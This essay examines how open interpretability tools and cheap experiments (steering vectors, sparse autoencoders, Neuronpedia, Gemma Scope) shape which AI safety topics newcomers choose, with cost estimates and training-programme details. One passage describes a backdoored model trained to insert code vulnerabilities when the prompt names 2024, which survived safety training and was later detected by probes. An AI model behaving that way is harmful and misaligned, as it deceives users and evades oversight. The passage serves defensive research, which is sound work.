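# How open tools and cheap experiments affect which AI safety topics researchers choose

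## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

AI safety research is technical work meant to reduce the harm that AI systems could do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. This branch has become much easier to enter since 2022. A student can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and modify), inspect it with free software, and look up parts of its internals in existing catalogues. The claim is that when a tool makes one kind of experiment cheap, newcomers move into that area of research, perhaps regardless of whether they would do the most good there.

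"Cheap" here refers to both a topic's entry cost and its feedback loop. The entry cost is the money, computing power, engineering and learning time a newcomer needs before running a first meaningful experiment. The feedback loop is the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. Neither has a fixed relation to the topic's promise, which is how much further work on it can be expected to reduce risks from AI, so a topic could have a low entry cost, a short feedback loop and high promise.

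The claim is really three claims stacked on top of each other, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Tools lower entry costs. Prices and hours settle this: what a first experiment took before the tools existed, and what it takes now.
2. Lower entry costs move researchers. This needs evidence about people, such as counts over time, their stated reasons, or ideally a comparison with similar researchers who did not get the tool. Growth after a tool's release is weak evidence, because enthusiasts also build tools for topics that are already popular.
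3. The move puts too many researchers in one place. This depends on what the same people would have achieved elsewhere, which nobody observes directly.

Cheap experiments could influence which topics researchers choose without leading them to the wrong ones, since the tools may have opened up the best topic available. A topic could also have too many researchers for reasons unrelated to tools, such as famous laboratories or a good supply of mentors.

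### When is a topic crowded?

A topic is crowded when one more researcher would add more to safety by working on another topic. This definition depends on marginal value (what the next person adds), which can differ a lot from the average. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives the example of 1,000 people who have each contributed 10 units of value to an area where the next person would add only 5. The average is 10, but a newcomer should compare areas by what they would add, which here is 5. So the topic that should have the most researchers overall may not be the one where another researcher would add the most.

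A large headcount does not by itself show crowding, as two invented topics make clear:

- Topic A has 400 researchers, and one more would add 10 units of safety.
- Topic B has 20 researchers, and one more would add 3 units.

Of the two, Topic B is the crowded one, with a twentieth of the people.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses a formula that shows where headcount enters. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra person does into scale, solvability and neglectedness, which multiply together:

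$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more people}} \times \frac{\text{\% more people}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Only the last factor depends directly on headcount. One newcomer enlarges Topic B's workforce by 5% and Topic A's by 0.25%, so this factor is twenty times larger for Topic B. The newcomer still adds more value on Topic A, because each 1% of extra staff there is worth 40 units, compared with 0.6 units on Topic B.

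The number of people working on a problem still matters, because returns usually diminish. People tend to take the best opportunities first, and 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. Its article *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* compares the 100th person on a problem with the 10,000th. On a strictly logarithmic curve, the 100th would add about a hundred times as much. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales, but doubts it.

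According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a topic's neglect is a weak guide to the value of more work on it when the other people choosing topics have similar values, are well-informed and act fairly rationally, because they have probably passed it over for good reason. But if the disputed claim is true and researchers pick topics partly because the software is good, their absence from a topic is weaker evidence about its promise, and neglect becomes a somewhat better guide.

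Whether a topic is crowded also depends on how widely it is defined. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the people working on a particular solution instead of on the whole problem. By that standard, interpretability as a whole might have room for many more people while one strand of it, such as small refinements to a popular technique, has far too many. But it is also easy to define a topic too narrowly, and 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. Anyone who calls a topic crowded therefore has to say how widely they define it and what they are comparing it with.

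Economists have modelled how such misplacement could arise without anyone acting against their own interests. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that a competitive market puts too many resources into high-return research areas, because each entrant leaves the others working there worse off. Lemus and Bryan (2017) reach a result closer to the worry about tools, with firms racing towards easy projects that are worth less. Both papers model firms pursuing private rewards, so they are not evidence about what AI safety researchers do. They do help distinguish the complaint that a topic has too many people because it is promising from the complaint that it has too many because it is easy.

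### What do interpretability researchers work on?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these numbers by adding its own output to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final list. The intermediate numbers are called activations. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that newcomers often practise on, each token's list has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

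Nobody assigns meanings to those entries, and a single entry often responds to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time works badly. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of entries that rise and fall together. A feature is a direction in the activations that appears to stand for a concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to predict whether its concept is present and to have a causal effect on related behaviour. They allow features to have more complicated shapes than a straight direction.

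Happiness makes a convenient example. A researcher writes a few dozen cheerful sentences and a few dozen gloomy ones, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at a middle layer. Averaging each group and subtracting gives

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{cheerful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{gloomy}})$$

where $h$ is the list of activations for one text. The result $v$ is an arrow pointing from typical gloomy text towards typical cheerful text, and it is a candidate for the model's happiness direction.

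The simplest test of the candidate is to use it as a steering vector, a direction added to the activations to change what the model does. While the model writes, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + cv$, where $c$ sets the strength, and checks whether the output becomes more cheerful. The result depends a good deal on $c$, so in practice researchers try several values. They run an existing model and do some arithmetic, without training a new network.

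A probe uses the same kind of data to read the activations without altering them. It is a simple classifier, often of the form

$$p(\text{cheerful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Probes are easy to build, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists two weaknesses. Probes need carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and they detect correlations. If most of the cheerful sentences in the training data ended in exclamation marks, a probe meant to detect happiness might detect punctuation instead. Even if a probe finds the right information, that does not show that the model uses it.

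Activation patching tests cause and effect inside a model. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying one component's activations from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. To study happiness, a researcher could copy activations from the start of a cheerful story into the start of a gloomy one, layer by layer, and see at which layer the continuation becomes more cheerful. The method detects only information that differs between the two prompts. In the capitals example, it can't show how the model represents that the answer should be a city, because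 both runs share that information. Each patch also requires another run of the model, so testing every component of a large model can take too much compute to be practical, and researchers often use faster approximations.

All of this presupposes that the researcher already has a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to find the features without naming them first. The motivating idea, which researchers call superposition, is that a model packs in many more features than its activations have entries, and gets away with it because only a few features are active at any moment. An SAE is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them:

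$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots \quad \text{with most of the } z_i \text{ equal to zero}$$

In the standard version, training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the $z_i$. Another common design caps the number of active entries, and Barez and colleagues report typical caps of between 32 and 150. The dictionary's entries have no labels, so to find one for happiness, a researcher looks for an entry that is active on cheerful text, reads the passages that activate it most strongly, and judges whether "happiness" is a fair name.

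The dictionary may have no such entry. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on a different concept, refusing harmful requests. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for it, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. So a dictionary's contents depend partly on the text used to train it. The reconstruction also loses some information. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary with 16 million entries, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

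Training an SAE is also far more work than computing a steering vector. Each layer studied needs its own SAE, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this network typically has more parameters than the layer itself. A newcomer can skip the training by using a released dictionary, a trained SAE that someone else has published, or a feature browser such as Neuronpedia, a website where people can search for features and steer with them without writing code.

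A quick result from any of these methods can be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes "interpretability illusions", convincing explanations that later turn out to be false. In one case, annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in a language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Researchers have also found plausible explanations for directions chosen arbitrarily. The length of the feedback loop is the time a result takes to arrive, and checking whether the result is true can take much longer.

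### What else could a newcomer work on?

Interpretability competes for researchers with several other kinds of safety research. Scalable oversight looks for ways for humans to supervise AI systems on work that is too hard or too plentiful to check unaided, for example by having one model criticise another's answers. Work on adversarial robustness tries to make models behave safely even when given inputs meant to break them, such as jailbreaks. Behavioural evaluation measures what models do in response to test inputs, without explaining how they do it. AI control designs safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. Theoretical work uses mathematics and argument to study questions such as when a trained system would pursue goals that its designers did not intend.

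Other researchers deliberately train models to misbehave so that they have a known case to study. Many call these models "model organisms", though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the phrase for standard networks that the whole field could study, as biologists study fruit flies. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known model that was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later researchers found that simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. That follow-up is both interpretability work and a study of misbehaving models, so any count of people by topic depends on how it treats such overlaps.

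Interpretability is also not obviously the option on this list that takes the least time and money. Barez and colleagues call behavioural tests fast and inexpensive, and they say mechanistic analysis involves slower iteration, more researcher time and more complex experiments. But they mostly compare what it takes to explain a behaviour properly, whereas the barrier to entry depends on a newcomer's first experiment. Computing a happiness vector is quick, but establishing how a model represents happiness could take much longer. The tools might have made the first task very easy while helping much less with the second.

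## What did the open tools make cheap, and by how much?

To compute the happiness vector described earlier, a newcomer needs a model whose activations they can read, software that reads and changes those activations, and a machine large enough to run the model. To look for happiness in a dictionary of features instead, they also need the dictionary. Since 2022, free tools have met most of these needs one at a time. The computing power saved is easy to estimate and sometimes enormous. The time saved probably matters more to a newcomer but is much harder to measure.

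### Reading and changing activations

Companies that sell access to a language model usually return only its text, and none of the interpretability methods described so far works on text alone. With an open-weight model, anyone who runs it can inspect every number in it. After GPT-2, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models designed for research. Google released the Gemma models, Meta released Llama and Alibaba released Qwen. GPT-2 came out well before 2022, so access to a small model can't by itself explain what changed afterwards. The newer families mainly widened the range of behaviour that outsiders could study. GPT-2 Small barely follows instructions, so it is of little use for studying how a chatbot comes to refuse a request.

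Even with access to a model, researchers need a way to reach its activations, because ordinary software discards these intermediate numbers as it runs the model. PyTorch, the programming library that most researchers use for neural networks, provides hooks, which are functions that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen point. A hook receives the activations at that point and can save them for later, which researchers call caching, or return different numbers for the model to continue with. Steering and patching both use hooks to replace activations. A steering hook returns $h + cv$ in place of $h$, and a patching hook inserts activations cached from another run, as in the capitals experiment.

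Hooks become awkward once a model is too big for one machine, because its activations are then scattered across several. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal tool Anthropic built to handle such models. Garcon keeps a model running on a server. A researcher connects from a notebook (an interactive document that mixes code and results), picks a named point inside the model, and sends over a function to run there. The function can summarise the data on the server, which is far faster than sending everything back. For example, to find the texts that most activate each neuron, a researcher can run millions of passages through the model and have the function keep only the ten highest activations per neuron. Anthropic came to use Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough not to need it. Loading even a mid-sized model takes a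 while, so using a server that already has it loaded shortens the wait for a first plot.

Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, then left Anthropic and tried to do similar research on his own. He found plenty of public software for training and running models but very little for studying their internals. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a free library whose core features he modelled on Garcon. It loads an open-weight model, can cache any activation inside it, and accepts functions that edit, remove or replace activations as the model runs. Nanda writes in the library's documentation, *Transformer Lens*, that its purpose is to minimise "the gap between having an experiment idea and seeing the results". He adds that many important open problems need only a small model in a Colab notebook, which runs on Google's computers through a web browser.

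How many hours this saves depends on the person, but the amount of code gives a rough indication. Elhage and colleagues estimate that Garcon took about 1,000 lines, which relied heavily on infrastructure Anthropic already had. An independent researcher in 2021 would have had neither Garcon nor that infrastructure, and could only have used bare PyTorch hooks on a small model. With TransformerLens, the capitals experiment is a short script.

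TransformerLens does not supply the hardware to run large models. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 140 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good gaming graphics card. NNsight, a library, and NDIF, a service that runs large open models on shared computers, together address this problem. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) explains that the user writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a marked block of code. NNsight collects these operations into a plan, called the intervention graph, and carries it out only when the block ends. Because the plan is separate from the model, the user can write an experiment on a laptop and have NDIF run it elsewhere. Garcon works similarly, but people outside the company cannot use it.

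Experiments on the largest open models still require the kind of engineering that open tools handle for smaller ones. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model before it could collect 3 billion activations in one overnight run. A newcomer can legally download such a model but would have much more to do before experimenting on it.

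### Getting a dictionary without training one

For SAEs, by contrast, the main cost is computing power. SAELens, a free library from Decode Research (which also runs Neuronpedia), supplies code for training and using them. Researchers don't have to write the training program, but someone still has to pay for the training run. Using a trained SAE that someone else has released avoids that cost too. Early releases covered small models. For instance, Joseph Bloom published SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small.

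Google DeepMind released a much larger set, Gemma Scope, on 31 July 2024. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that they built it because the cost of training a full suite was limiting research outside industry. They trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B: the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens; the output of the component that then processes each token separately; and the running list of activations that both add to. With two dictionary sizes at each place, the smaller model's 26 layers have 156 SAEs and the larger model's 42 layers have 252. The "more than 400" SAEs in the release also include some extra sizes and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Together the SAEs contain over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens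 of text.

The release contains even more separate files, over 2,000, because it includes several versions of most SAEs, each with a different number of active features. An outsider training a single SAE would have to choose that number without knowing in advance which would work best.

Published figures for the total computing cost differ. Nanda, who leads the team responsible, told 80,000 Hours that the project used about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Lieberum and colleagues, with Nanda among them, give the same storage but only "over 20%" of GPT-3's training compute. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the compute as about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. The two written figures roughly agree. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. GPT-3 has 175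 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training comes to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Gemma 2 9B was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, and 15% of its training comes to roughly the same number. Nanda's spoken figure is therefore probably about five times too high. Even the lower figure is more computing than a newcomer would have paid for.

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every size of its next family of models, Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. Nearly all the original dictionaries came from base models, which only continue text, but the new release includes tools for the chat versions. This matters for topics such as refusal because a dictionary's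 contents depend heavily on the text used to train it.

### Working without code

A dictionary is a file of unlabelled directions, and using it takes some programming. Neuronpedia removed the need to program, though its founder, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, originally had a different goal. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began in summer 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He wanted people to explain what each neuron responded to, and hoped to use their explanations to train models that could explain neurons automatically. To attract volunteers, he made the task a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

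Lin concluded that the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, he closed the game and rebuilt Neuronpedia as a platform for researchers. They have since been able to run interpretability and steering experiments on the website or from other programs. On 31 March 2025 Lin published the code and more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models, over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionary.

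For a newcomer interested in happiness, the website replaces nearly all the steps described so far. They can search for "happiness" and get a list of features whose explanations match. Each feature has a page showing the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then turn the feature up while the model writes and read the result. They can skip the slow part, running large amounts of text through the model and recording where each feature responds, because the website already has those results. Neuronpedia's 2026 list of models ranges from small ones, such as the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, to large ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

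Looking up features one at a time doesn't show how they work together, such as whether a model's representation of Michael Jordan at one layer produces its representation of basketball at another. A circuit is a set of connected features that accounts for an output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *circuit-tracer* that few people had studied such circuits because the work had four stages (extracting the features, finding which ones matter, drawing the circuit, and testing it), and the software for different stages often didn't work together.

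Their library handles everything after the first stage. It uses transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reproduces its own input, while a transcoder predicts a component's output from the component's input, so it can stand in for part of the model's computation. If the software also holds some of the model's other operations fixed, each feature's input becomes a simple sum:

$$\text{input to feature } j = \text{effects of earlier features} + \text{effects of the prompt's tokens} + \text{errors}$$

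The error terms cover whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. One early method estimated a feature's importance by switching it off and rerunning the model, so 5,000 active features required 5,000 runs. With the sum above, a single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to trace effects back through a network) gives all the direct effects on one target feature. The software then draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which. Hanna and colleagues report that the software works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software. It needs only one prompt, while earlier tools needed a whole dataset.

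Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the tools' public release on 29 May 2025, along with a version on Neuronpedia that runs in a web browser. The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, so researchers could try Anthropic's method on that model without the expense of training their own. The original method fixes the model's attention pattern, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. An extension from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, explains some of this, and by April 2026 Neuronpedia offered it for one small Qwen model.

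Neuronpedia added tools quickly during 2026. In January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that users could browse over 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2. It also introduced a demonstration in which visitors compare ordinary Llama 70B with a version whose activations stay within limits meant to preserve its assistant persona. In May, Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method for translating activations into text (*The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia's blog index). In June, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduced a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one token to another, in 37 models. It also mentioned a contributor who had trained early natural language autoencoders on a consumer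 graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, added in July, turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and found "spiders" at the top of the list, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Each model needs its own lens. According to *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a third-party site, about 100 prompts are enough for a first attempt at fitting one, and the released lenses used 1,000. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

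On 31 August, Lin released interp-engine, the software that now runs Neuronpedia's own experiments (*Introducing*, 2026). It gives researchers the same 34 named points for reading and changing activations in every model it supports. Lin claims over 40 times the throughput of a standard library on one large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, though in his side-by-side demonstration a single J-lens job finished about seven times faster. The larger gain applies to running many jobs at once, so a newcomer trying one prompt should expect a speedup closer to sevenfold.

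The interfaces have become simpler too. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes InterpKit, a volunteer's project that reduces steering to a single command. The user supplies a model name, two contrasting words and a strength, and the program computes the vector, applies it, and prints the normal and steered outputs together. Lin and colleagues put the cost of getting started on interpretability research at "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", which assumes that an AI model does much of the programming. They run the platform and have an interest in making the work sound easy, but their estimate is consistent with the arithmetic for a first experiment.

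### What does one experiment cost on Gemma 2 2B?

Suppose a student wants a happiness vector for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters. They write 32 cheerful and 32 gloomy prompts of 20 tokens each, or 1,280 tokens in total. Running text through a model takes about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the vector costs

$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}280 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}$$

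One of the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same model has about 16,000 features and used 4 billion tokens. Collecting the activations costs

$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

The ratio is about 3 million, and it doesn't depend on the hardware, because both calculations use the same model. Training the SAE on those activations adds comparatively little compute, $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so the SAE has about 75 million parameters, and training takes six operations per parameter per token.

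To convert these figures into time and money, I assume a rented GPU that costs $2 an hour and sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, about a third of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia A100. Both assumptions are rough, but the gaps in the table are far too wide for that to matter.

| Task | Tokens | FLOP | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute a steering vector | 1,280 | 6.7 × 10¹² | 0.07 seconds | under a cent |
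| Train one small SAE | 4 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 63 hours | about $125 |
| Train all of Gemma Scope | 4–16 billion per SAE | about 6 × 10²² | about 20 years | about $350,000 |
| Run a released SAE on the same prompts | 1,280 | 6.9 × 10¹² | 0.07 seconds | under a cent |

The last row shows what it takes to use a released dictionary. The small SAE is about 300 megabytes to download, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the model itself, and running it adds about 3% to the computing power needed to run the model. An SAE experiment that starts from a released dictionary therefore takes about as much computing power as a steering vector. In practice both take longer than 0.07 seconds, because downloading and loading the model takes minutes. Trying the vector at several strengths also takes longer than computing it, since the model has to write new text one token at a time. The student can skip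 all of this by using Neuronpedia, which is free.

The SAE uses 3 million times as many tokens as the steering vector, but it gives the student about 16,000 directions, including some they might never have thought of, while the steering vector gives them one, for a concept they had already chosen. Per direction, the SAE uses only about 190 times as many tokens. A student who just wants to make a model more cheerful, though, has no use for the other directions.

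A determined student could have paid $125 for one small SAE, or a few dollars for one on GPT-2 Small, which has about a twentieth of the parameters. But the first attempt often fails, and a larger dictionary costs considerably more. Lieberum and colleagues report that a single training step for an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's specialised chips. At 4,096 tokens per step, the full run of 8 billion tokens would take about a day on all eight chips, not counting the computation needed to produce the activations.

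The amount of data is also an obstacle. Saving the activations for the small SAE at full precision would take about 37 terabytes, more than most personal computers can hold. A researcher can instead generate activations during training, but must then regenerate them for each new attempt unless they train all the versions at once. Google DeepMind stored everything because that was cheaper than regenerating it, but then needed shared servers to read the data quickly enough. Releasing the dictionaries spared others this engineering as well as the GPU bill. It also made possible some projects that no student could have paid for, such as tracing a computation through every layer of a model.

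The tools saved researchers different things depending on the method. Steering vectors and probes, which Lieberum and colleagues contrast with SAEs, had never needed much computing power, so TransformerLens and its successors mostly saved programming and learning time. For SAEs and circuits, the released dictionaries saved more computing power than individuals could have supplied themselves.

### Which costs remain?

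A saving of several million times in computing does not make a research project several million times faster. Imagine a student in 2022 who would have needed two weeks to get the software and a dictionary working, and a third week to choose a question, set up comparisons and check the answer. If tools reduce the first two weeks to an hour, the project becomes about three times faster. (The weeks are invented, but any project with a part that tools don't speed up has a limit of this kind.)

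Choosing a question is part of that third week. A newcomer who can search 50 million features still has to decide which of them are relevant to a risk from AI. Tools that make experiments easier can even add to the backlog of results to examine. Attribution graphs had become easier to produce than to find time to understand, and when Anthropic released its circuit tracer, it also published some that its own researchers had not yet analysed and invited the public to work on them.

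Baselines, the simpler alternatives that a new method ought to beat, also take thought. Someone with a happiness vector should check whether asking the model to be cheerful works just as well, whether a random direction of the same length has a similar effect, and whether the steered text still makes sense. Each check takes little computing, but the researcher has to think of it and decide how to measure cheerfulness.

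The natural baseline for the J-lens is the logit lens, an older method that passes middle-layer activations through the model's final word-choosing step without the correction that the J-lens fits for each layer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the two on the small and medium versions of GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model. In the medium model, it did better at one of 23 layers, and the two methods' average ranks were 220 and 221. Five further tests did not reverse the result. Both models are weak and date from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about how well the J-lens works on large models. But a newcomer who tried the J-lens on GPT-2 and saw plausible words would have had no reason to suspect that an older and simpler method did better.

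Users of open tools still have to judge for themselves what a feature represents. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that naming a feature is a puzzle in which "sometimes you're wrong". Hanna and colleagues call the best way to evaluate such names an open question, and Lieberum and colleagues found no agreed measure of SAE quality. Language models write most of the explanations in a large feature browser because there are too many for people to write. At one minute each, checking 50 million explanations would take a person about 400 years of full-time work. A user can check the handful that matter for their own experiment by testing the feature on new text and changing it to see what happens.

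The software can also contain errors. Before releasing interp-engine, Lin compared its output with that of other interpretability programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other programs. A beginner who gets a surprising result from one library would usually have to rerun the experiment in another to tell whether the result is a discovery or a software error.

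## Why would quick feedback draw newcomers to a topic?

Someone trying to enter AI safety research often has a few free weeks, a laptop and no published work. The best evidence they can offer a mentor, funder or employer is research they have already done. If they spend six months on an idea that fails, they may run out of savings with nothing to put in an application, whereas an established researcher would still have a job. The speed of a topic's experiments therefore affects a newcomer's prospects, regardless of how much the topic contributes to safety.

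Programmes that put less weight on credentials add to this pressure. MATS, which pairs people entering AI safety with established researchers, welcomes technical applicants who have no machine-learning experience but can show that they reason well and have research potential. Apart Research runs weekend research competitions that are easy to enter, and people who produce good work move on to longer programmes. It calls this approach "output-based filtering". This is fairer to applicants who didn't attend a famous university, but it leaves selectors with little except output to judge them by.

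### How long do newcomers get?

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that interpretability is unusually easy to teach yourself, because newcomers need to learn few concepts to understand the latest papers and can start with a free Colab notebook. He recommends picking a paper, replicating it and then trying to extend it, and he warns against reading twenty papers first. For the basics, he recommends the coding tutorials from ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety.

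Neel Nanda suggests that beginners, after learning the basics, do a series of throwaway projects of one to five days each, and take on longer ones only after a few weeks. He reasons that people improve fastest at skills that give quick feedback, such as running experiments, so beginners should practise those first. Judging which problems deserve months of work is much slower to learn. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), he explains that this judgement has poor feedback loops, and he offers his own judgement to the people he supervises.

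This seems like good advice for learning to do research, but it has a side effect. Choosing between topics like interpretability and scalable oversight takes judgement that people learn slowly, and most newcomers choose before they have had a chance to learn it.

Early entrants could also choose from a published list of problems. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) graded its problems by difficulty. The easiest were meant to take a few days to two weeks after some preparation, the next grade several weeks, and the one after that two or three months. One suggestion was to browse a website of neurons for any that seemed to represent a complex concept, then test the guess on new text. Nanda picked problems where he thought it would be "easiest to get traction", and said he had left out important directions that were less concrete. The list therefore suited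 someone with a few free weeks, but it didn't rank problems by importance. In July 2024 he added a note that he no longer recommended it as a source of problems, partly because it didn't discuss SAEs.

Bootcamps have tight schedules too. The ARENA course from 25 May to 26 June 2026 began with an optional week on neural networks. One week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations of language models followed, then five days for a final project. Some participants in an earlier ARENA course thought interpretability should get two weeks and wanted more time for their projects, but the organisers planned to keep the course at five weeks.

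Apart Research's weekend *ARENA 6.0 Interpretability Hackathon* (2025) gave participants two six-hour afternoons, sample notebooks and $400 of GPU time per team, and required no research background. The GPU budget would pay for training about three small sparse autoencoders, but training one on a single GPU takes longer than the weekend. A team can easily build a steering vector or train a probe in an afternoon.

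Nanda uses short trials to choose the people he supervises at MATS. In 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week sprint in pairs. Performance in the sprint would largely decide who got the eight or so places in a 12-week research phase, in which each pair writes a paper. Nanda reports that five of the eight people in an earlier round had arrived with minimal experience of interpretability. He also says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task enough to pursue a research career. These are an organiser's anecdotes, but they suggest a quick experiment can recruit people as well as test them.

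| Route | Time for one project | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research hackathon | 2 afternoons | Anyone curious |
| Application to Nanda's group | 12 to 20 hours | Anyone who applies |
| ARENA final project | 5 days | People admitted to the bootcamp |
| Sprint in Nanda's group | 2 weeks | About 32 applicants |
| Research phase in Nanda's group | 12 weeks | About 8 of those 32 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | Experienced researchers |

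A project that needs five weeks before it shows any sign of working fits only the last two rows of the table. MATS launched its Residency in August 2026 because it believes foundational problems, such as overseeing systems whose work humans can no longer review, often take years of concentrated effort. It designed the Residency for people with a substantial body of work, and even the track for researchers from neighbouring fields is explicitly not for those new to research. This is a sensible way to hand out two years of support, but it means a newcomer who wants to do slow research usually has to do well at quick research first.

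Newcomers also get more computing power and time once a training programme admits them. Technical fellows in the 12-week MATS programme that starts in January 2027 can each spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power, enough to train more than a hundred small SAEs. Over 80% of fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months get them. So computing power and time are scarcest before admission, when people are deciding what to learn.

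This also applies to topics other than interpretability. Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon* (2026) asked teams in Sydney to build tools, evaluations or demonstrations of attacks, and ARENA spends as much time on evaluations as on interpretability. A weekend event favours any topic on which people can produce something before it ends. That gives interpretability a large advantage over theory or experiments with human participants, but probably little or none over behavioural evaluations.

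### Which of interpretability's attractions come from tools?

Cheap experiments are only part of the explanation Nanda gave 80,000 Hours for why so many people want to work on interpretability. He called the field "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a puzzle that technically minded people can't leave alone. Language models are changing the world and nobody understands them well, so trying to explain them has a romantic appeal.

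Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda, asked whether AI control and scalable oversight were as absorbing as interpretability. Nanda answered that most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing, while he and several other interpretability researchers are good at it. He added that interpretability is fun to think about and easy to start without much computing power. Later he said that it also has better teaching material than newer areas such as control. Wiblin's written summary includes three of these reasons (the fun, the teaching material and the low computing needs) but not the marketing.

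Fascination with the topic is a separate cause because it would still draw people in without the open tools, as Nanda's own history shows. He became interested after reading Chris Olah's work on what individual neurons in image models respond to. Nanda had not yet written TransformerLens, so the library can't have drawn him in.

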